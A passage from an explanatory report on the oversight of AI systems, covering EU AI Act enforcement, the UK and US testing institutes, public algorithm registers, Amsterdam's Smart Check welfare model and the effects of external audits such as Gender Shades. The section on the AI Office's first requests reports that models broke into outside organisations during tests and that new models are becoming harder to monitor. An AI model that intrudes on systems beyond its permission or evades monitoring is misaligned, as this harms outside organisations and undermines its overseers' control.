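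Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

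### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

In October, the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November, the Commission had asked for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,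 it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

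Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the AI Office could have little authority over unreleased models, including the internal prototype that was the main model in OpenAI's case.

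METR published its findings on the OpenAI incident in August, two months before the Commission disclosed its questions. But OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, while the Commission can ask about matters OpenAI would rather not discuss and can fine a company that gives misleading answers.

### British and American testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began testing frontier models before the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers. Neither AISI nor CAISI was set up to regulate developers.

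| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the government's technology department, which set it up in 2023 without a law of its own | Part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department |
| Access | By agreement with developers, often before release | By agreement with developers; it also tests models that anyone can download |
| What it publishes | Test results, research and free testing software | Guidance and selected test results |
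| Can it stop a release? | No | No |

Voluntary access can be extensive. For its December 2026 test on a simulated company network, AISI used OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, an option customers don't have. A developer that depends on a government's goodwill may also hesitate to refuse a request. But the developer controls when testing starts, and the testers have no legal remedy if it withholds the most capable version.

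The two institutes have published results from joint tests, including 2024 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's agreement because the weights were public.

OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different ways to strengthen government testing in the United States. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyses OpenAI's June 2026 plan, which would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would have little effect. Anthropic's plan, modelled on aviation safety, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This check is much stronger, but a wrong result would do more damage, so developers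 would need clear criteria and a way to appeal.

### The June 2026 executive order

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Some critics had feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, but the final order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also places the review in the security establishment instead of CAISI.

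Within weeks, the government had intervened in two releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations vetted by the government, under pressure from the administration, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) explains.

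The Trump administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

Critics with different politics have made the same charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary and suggests the administration acted against Anthropic partly because of their dispute over military use of Claude.

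The charge of unwritten licensing seems right about the effect, because a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's model off the market has little reason to treat a request as optional. The evidence of a political motive is weaker, because advanced models had real hacking abilities and the government also restricted OpenAI, which wasn't in the same dispute.

In some ways this arrangement is worse than a formal licence. A licensing law would normally set out criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Without published rules, developers can't tell what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether a model passed a test or officials chose not to object. Some secrecy is justified because detailed results could help attackers, but the government could publish the procedure and criteria without revealing how to misuse a model.

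### Researchers' access to platform data

Public authorities can also open companies' records to outside researchers. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows this for very large online platforms and search engines.

Under Article 40, researchers can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. They can also seek internal data, such as the results of a platform's experiments with its recommender system. This second route opened in October 2025 and requires a regulator's approval:

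1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. The application must show a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, the source of funding and a plan for protecting the data. The researcher must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the application. For many American platforms, that country is Ireland.
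3. If it approves, the regulator sends the platform a request with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator decides on the platform's objection within another 15 days.

The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. For example, a researcher could ask how often a platform recommended posts about self-harm to teenagers. The researcher chooses the question and the regulator decides on access, so the platform has less control than it would over an auditor it hired. However, needing approval slows the process, and a researcher may not know which internal records exist.

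The Commission showed that it will enforce Article 40 when it fined X in 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT now faces stricter duties, so researchers should also be able to request data about it. Article 40 doesn't apply to AI developers without a designated platform or search engine, and it was written for platform data, not for inspecting a model's weights.

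### Expertise, speed and independence

Before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit therefore had little more than one member for each company that received a request in August. Pour Demain, a policy organisation cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but the panel can't replace full-time investigators.

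Governments have some expertise that private auditors lack, such as classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Khan warns that using this expertise to test models would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in a usable form. She also points out that the United States has only about five frontier labs, so having the government assess them might be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors.

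Enforcement is slow even with enough staff. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At the same pace, a case opened against OpenAI now would finish around the end of 2028, when OpenAI would probably be selling very different models. Emergency measures could help with an immediate danger, but they wouldn't speed up an ordinary case. Some of the delay protects companies from hasty decisions, since officials have to gather evidence that can survive a court challenge.

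Political pressure can affect public testers much as the hope of repeat business affects private ones. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could do this without new legislation. The US government renamed its own institute CAISI that year and also gave it the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This may make it harder for the institute to publish a damaging result about an American developer. A mandate in legislation gives more protection, though politicians can still cut the budget or discourage enforcement.

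Public authorities rely on companies' cooperation, and this is the hardest weakness to remove. Even a regulator that can demand any document has to know what to ask for, and the developer usually prepares the answer. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties on developers depend on the developers' own declarations.

Random checks would help a small office with this problem. If the AI Office drew three of 30 developers by lot each year and repeated their safety tests, each developer would face a 10% chance of a check in any year and a 41% chance of at least one over five years. The AI Office could check the work of private auditors in the same way. But repeating known tests wouldn't reveal a concealed model, so the open letter also calls for the means to verify how developers use their computing power.

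## Oversight of governments' own use of AI

Governments use AI systems themselves, for example to choose which welfare applicants to investigate or which garages to inspect. People who distrust these systems can't switch to another provider, and the officials who run the systems belong to the same government that makes the rules. Audit offices, courts, ombudsmen and the press provide most of the outside checks, but all of them first have to find out that a system exists.

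### Public registers of algorithms

A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use. An entry in the Dutch register gives a system's purpose, status, data sources and contact details. It also lists any impact assessments and explains how staff use the output. The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* describes Smart Check, a model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation.

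Readers can learn from this entry what Smart Check was for and which personal data it used, and can then ask the city for documents. But they can't check the city's claims about how well the system worked. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping its trial of the model, and marked the system "Out of use". In the text, the city still describes the trial as under way and claims that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do. The entry omits the trial's results, which were much less favourable.

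Registers also differ in what they count:

| | Netherlands | UK | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,381 in May 2026 | 125 in April 2026 | About 3,600 for 2025 |
| What they cover | Simple and complex algorithms, including those of cities | Mainly tools of central government departments | AI at every stage, including retired systems |
| Known gaps | Many national AI systems missing in 2024 | Tools that departments haven't identified; exempt information | Defence, intelligence and most basic research |

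The number of entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register has grown quickly, but nobody can tell from the entries how many systems are missing. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, counted 433 AI systems that the national government was using or had tested. Only 5% were in the register, according to *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (DutchNews, 2024), and government bodies hadn't properly assessed the risks of about half. In *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the Dutch data protection authority called for compulsory registration.

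*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the British government met a target of publishing a record for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and relied on departments to identify their own tools. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people cheat the system.

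Reports of how much the US federal government's use of AI grew in 2025 range from 70% to 105%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) supports the higher figure by comparing 3,611 uses with the 1,757 that agencies first reported for 2024. The lower figure is consistent with a later count of 2,133 in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Some of the increase reflects a change in what was counted. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

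American agencies also decide which of their systems are "high-impact" and so need extra safeguards. FedScoop found that some agencies removed this label around the April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they weren't, often because AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Employers in New York City can use similar reasoning to avoid a bias audit. In both cases, an outsider can't tell how much weight staff give the software.

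### How an audit office examines algorithms

A national audit office can demand records that a register leaves out, and it reports to the legislature instead of to the minister responsible. The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit began by introducing a framework, in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), that covers ethics as well as technical quality. According to a summary from the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European audit offices, the framework links each audit question to a risk. The seriousness of the risk depends on the technique, the data and the effect on citizens. For instance, an auditor might ask whether officials had checked a model for bias, then look for the answer in test records and interviews.

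For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine government organisations. They ranged from a simple tool for sending traffic fines to the right address to one that partly automated decisions on housing benefit. Six of the nine failed the basic requirements. The Court didn't choose them at random, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail.

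The Netherlands Court of Audit sent its recommendations to ministers and parliament. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) warned that switching an algorithm off can have drawbacks, since staff at the Social Insurance Bank had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse after the bank stopped using one. Parliament can follow up an audit by questioning the auditors. In June 2026, for example, its digital affairs committee sent the Court written questions about that year's audits of three ministries, as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) records.

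A March 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) shows how auditors can find AI systems missing from an agency's inventory. GAO examined how the tax agency, the IRS, uses AI at the request of two members of Congress. It compared the agency's internal inventory with federal law, official guidance and the agency's own policies, and tested the data for blank fields and inconsistent dates. It also read documents and interviewed officials to look for missing systems. The New York State Comptroller similarly rechecked employers that the city had already reviewed.

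The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, including 65 sensitive or research projects that the agency didn't have to publish. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the system would benefit the agency. GAO also found that the inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. The IRS started work on a system for spotting insider threats in November 2022 but didn't list it until June 2025.

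The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including better quality checks on the inventory and a plan to fill gaps in AI skills. One research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The audit assessed the agency's records and management but did not test whether its models select the right taxpayers. It took nearly two years, during which the inventory kept growing.

GAO has found similar problems elsewhere. For fiscal year 2022, only five agencies' inventories were comprehensive, while 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Agencies evidently can't be relied on to keep a legally required register unless somebody checks it.

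### Courts, ombudsmen and records requests

Courts can stop a system that other checks have failed to stop, as with SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that combined data from tax, welfare and other authorities to flag people for investigation. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, warned that the plans hardly limited the use of personal data. The government largely ignored these warnings, and parliament passed the law without debate.

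Six organisations, including a trade union and a national council of welfare clients, sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a fraud-detection system. The government kept SyRI's risk model secret even from the judges, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to privacy. The court could rule without knowing whether the model was accurate because it was judging the law that allowed it. For the same reason, the ruling left other fraud-detection systems largely unaffected.

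An ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, may notice a pattern without knowing that software is involved. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families who received childcare benefits. The public did not learn until 2019 that the government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles in the benefits system. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

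Journalists can use freedom-of-information laws to request code, test results and correspondence. Sometimes they discover that a check was never done. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Private contractors can be harder to examine. GIJN recounts that when Amnesty International investigated Denmark's welfare-fraud algorithms, a contractor withheld details of its contracts, citing confidentiality obligations.

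Even after these scandals, independent evaluations of public systems in use are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an exception that audits a working public employment system using five years of its decisions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. The city's caseworkers already sent suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real errors.

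The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and did not use gender, nationality or age. Staff could see how each characteristic affected the score. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte were among those who approved the project.

In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

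| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% harder on non-Dutch applicants. By the last measure, it was harder on Dutch applicants, a conflict like the one in the COMPAS dispute. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

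To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, for instance, they gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. This removed most of the gap between nationalities. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city didn't notice because it hadn't tested for that.

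The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model in a 2023 pilot, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners.

Some of this may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, close to the rates in the earlier test, the 95% interval for the ratio of women's to men's wrongful flag rates would run from about 0.98 to 1.52. That range just includes 1, which would mean equal rates. The city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, which was fair on these assumptions. The inconclusive result was also a good reason not to continue, since the city had made preventing discrimination a condition of the project.

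Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, states that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that needed one. The model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so neither side could compare the two methods on the same applications. Lighthouse suspects that the city set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

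In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The project manager had wanted another year or so to improve the model. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased too. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

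Amsterdam's internal checks found the main problem, and the journalists confirmed it independently and discovered the effect on parents. They had requested the model's code and documents in January 2023, and the city released them immediately, whereas similar requests elsewhere had taken Lighthouse Reports more than a year. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse knows of. Other governments could copy it, but the reporters had to trust the city's numbers, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

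### What affected people contribute

In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check and an analysis of its bias to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, objecting to the use of age as a risk factor, the amount of personal data involved, and the lack of transparency and democratic control.

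The developers removed age and some other variables, but the other two objections were about whether the city should have such a system at all. The bias test measured whether needless investigations fell equally on different groups. The council asked whether the city should be scoring every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the 3% figure understates what it could have found. Still, proportionality was a reasonable criterion, and no statistical fairness test would have included it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

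Critics of this kind of consultation usually object that officials can adopt the convenient suggestions and ignore the rest. Amsterdam went ahead with the pilot against the council's advice. On its research site, the city calls citizen participation "crucial". Participation did change the model, but the city stopped only after its own results made the project hard to defend. Elected city councillors had little more influence, because they learned of the pilot only in the month the city planned to start it.

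Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The stated reason was an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly. The decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), doesn't mention Smart Check. The city set up a new advisory council a year later under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city executive appoints the council's members and must consider their advice if it arrives on time, but doesn't have to follow it.

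If such a council had a veto, a small panel that may not represent everyone on welfare could block a model that treats people better than caseworkers do. Smart Check's project manager believed the Participation Council would never have approved the model. Even without giving the council a veto, the city could have published a reply to each objection and let elected councillors vote before it used the model on real applicants. The welfare clients' council that sued over SyRI didn't have a veto either, but it could take its objections to a court that could rule against the state.

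## Whether audits change what companies do

Amsterdam's officials stopped their welfare pilot because they read their own test results and had the power to act on them. Outside auditors usually lack that power, so their findings reduce harm only if four things happen. Someone with influence has to read the finding, and the finding has to identify a product and a fault precisely enough that the company can't blame anyone else. A regulator, customer or competitor then has to give the company a reason to repair the fault, and somebody has to check the repair. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only 24% of findings would lead to a checked repair.

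### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Researchers have rarely followed an audit through all four steps. The best-documented case began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women (4.4% of the people in one), so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

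In spring 2017 the services classified 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly, but they misclassified 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women and less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. Some African portraits were of lower quality, which might have explained the gap, so *Gender Shades* gives separate results for South Africa, whose portraits were as sharp as the European ones. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors in the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

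The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published the names in February 2018. They borrowed this procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw give the company some time before announcing it. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. Some figures in the table come from subtracting the published improvements from the 2017 results.

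| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions within about seven months. IBM tested its new version on a copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Without the second audit, the public would have had only IBM's figure, which was much too favourable.

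### Did naming the companies cause the repairs?

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The improvement was also largest for the group that the audit had singled out, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the services already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve on that group.

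Subtracting the unnamed companies' improvement from the named companies' improvement would give an estimate of the effect of being named, but nobody tested the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017. IBM improved least of the three named companies, reducing its error rate on darker-skinned women by 17.7 percentage points. To match that, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49%, close to random guessing, and Kairos with about 40%, so the named companies probably improved more.

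That still doesn't establish that naming the companies caused the change. The researchers had picked them partly for their market share, not at random, and some may have been working on an update anyway. Five companies is also a very small sample. Because the first paper explained how to rebuild the benchmark, a company could have tuned its software to the benchmark's portraits of politicians.

### What later audits of face analysis found

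A later re-audit found a similar pattern. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of celebrities. Auditors had already publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon for errors in guessing sex, and both had released new versions. Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, had notably larger gaps between groups on that task. Here too, the unaudited company has no earlier result for comparison, but this is the second time that such a company did worse.

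The repairs were narrow. In *Saving Face*, Microsoft's service predicted sex correctly for 99.9% of the faces but age for only 74%. *Two-Face* (2021) found that services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ still made more errors on Black people when predicting sex, age and smiles, and that the gaps widened when the researchers altered the photographs. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) tested whether services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google could find a face in a degraded picture, and found that they generally failed more often on people who were older, darker-skinned or masculine in appearance.

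A company could have fixed every problem reported in *Gender Shades* and still sold the police a dangerous product. *Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex, but the software that leads to arrests matches a face to a name. The US government's standards agency tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

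Free tools seem to have improved less than the commercial ones, perhaps because they have no customers to lose. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found that Amazon's classifier was consistently accurate, while the open tool DeepFace did far worse on women the study classed as unattractive than on those it classed as attractive. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), DeepFace correctly classified 69% of the "happy" women produced by one image generator but only 11% of the "unhappy" ones.

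Auditors now use DeepFace themselves. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used it to measure gender stereotypes in 8,100 generated images and reports 76.4% men. If the true figure were 50%, DeepFace would have had to mistake more than half of the women for men. One author checked 50 images by hand and disagreed with DeepFace on two, but an error that large would have produced about 13 disagreements. The finding therefore probably holds, though a less careful audit could report DeepFace's errors as findings.

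Nobody can now repeat the original test exactly. Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European privacy law protects many of the portraits, so the group has stopped providing them and offers the companies' original results instead. IBM has left the market, and Microsoft decided to retire its sex classifier. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon restricted sales to the police in 2020, during mass protests over the murder of George Floyd, so it is impossible to tell how much the audit contributed.

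To address the failures that the audit had found, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

### Which audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues looked for the effects of audits by academics, journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. They counted fines, policy changes, repairs and even press coverage of a neglected problem. They judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. One investigation led to the abolition of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Legal campaigners also had successes, such as the reversal of algorithmic exam grades in Britain. The British data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

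Academic audits usually had no clear effect. Only 14% of abstracts of academic product audits contained the word "accountability", and few of the papers demanded a specific change. Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's target, goals and publicity matter more than the details of its measurements. An auditor who names a company and says what it should do is harder to ignore. Kun concludes from their work that an auditor should begin by stating the problem and the goal, as well as a method.

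The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue's hiring software was too general to force any changes. Critics said the report lacked the detail to support specific demands. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

The advice to be specific is sensible, but the survey can't show how often audits work. For journalism, it examined ProPublica and The Markup, which are prominent partly because their investigations got results, and it didn't count the investigations that led nowhere. For consultancies and law firms, the survey is instead biased towards missing successes, because their clients may fix faults without the public hearing about it.

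### What a repair cost advertisers on Facebook

Investigations by journalists also contributed to a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing advertisements. Meta agreed to change how it delivers these ads and built a "Variance Reduction System" to bring the mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Guidehouse, a consultancy, was the independent reviewer.

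*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real advertisements. The system reduced the variance, but it also raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people.

The settlement's terms allowed this. They are based on impressions, so showing an ad ten times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to each of ten women. They also let Meta close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that would have seen it more. If an apartment ad would have reached 1,000 White users and 600 Black users from audiences of equal size, Meta could comply by reaching 600 of each, which would not help anyone find a home. The terms also allowed Meta to apply the system only to small advertisers.

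The researchers' own method increased exposure for every group and cost advertisers less, which suggests that the higher prices were avoidable. An official reviewer who checked only the agreed measure would have had no reason to look at prices. The case strongly supports letting outsiders re-audit a repair to see whether it fixes the original harm, here by measuring people's chance of seeing a housing ad, as well as whether it meets the terms of the settlement.

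### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu argue in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that a weak audit can do active harm. They call it audit-washing when an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company follows the law or accepted norms, so the company gets credit for work it hasn't done.

The damage a weak audit does depends on how much buyers rely on it. Suppose that 20 of 100 products on a market have a serious flaw, and that buyers' own checks would catch 10 of them, while the audit catches only two. If buyers trust the audit and stop checking, 18 flawed products come into use instead of 10. If they keep checking, the audit does no harm and may do a little good.

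Goodman and Tréhu support the argument with cases. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts ruled against the company, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessor had measured Google against the company's own goals. HireVue used its audit in marketing, but anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

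Their longest example, Facebook's civil rights audit, is less clearly a case of false assurance. The company commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' 89-page final report in 2020 called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. This audit failed at the third step because, although the auditors had told the truth, nobody could force Facebook to fix the problems they found.

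The cases show that companies use weak audits for publicity, but not how many customers or regulators became less vigilant as a result. Without that number, we can't tell whether audit-washing does more harm than having no audit.

### Audits or bans

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made the more fundamental objection that auditing a product, even competently, means accepting that it should exist. It argues that audits and impact assessments impose procedures, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business, whereas a clear prohibition would force the company to change its business. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Amazon have promoted their own auditing tools, and so help decide what counts as a fair system. Researchers and affected communities, who have far less money, are left to do the work of finding harm.

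The claim that audits entrench large firms has some support. Goodman and Tréhu accept that audits can divert money from innovation, which hurts small companies most, and that companies may do no more than a measurable standard requires. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that traditional audit firms would standardise researchers' ambitious methods or dilute them by spreading the work among subcontractors. The first EU platform audits partly support this warning, since large accounting firms did much of the work and declined to give assurance on the algorithms.

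Facial recognition is AI Now's strongest example. If the police scan every face in a crowd, someone who objects to the scanning gains little from software that recognises darker-skinned women more accurately. She may even be worse off, because a more accurate product is easier to sell.

But *Gender Shades* also counts against the claim that audits displace bans. Campaigners cited it in letters urging Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and cities including San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville later restricted or banned the technology. The audit may not have caused those laws, but it didn't prevent them. Plaintiffs also need the kind of evidence that audits produce, as the housing settlement shows, and so do public bodies deciding whether to buy a system.

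AI Now credits independent audits, including *Gender Shades*, with galvanising opposition to harmful systems. It also prefers regulators' narrow inspections, such as the Australian inspection of Trivago, to broad audits without a defined harm. It objects to making audits the main policy. That seems right where people oppose a use of AI no matter how well it works, but where they object to errors or unequal treatment, legislators need someone to measure the problem before they decide whether to require a repair or ban the system.

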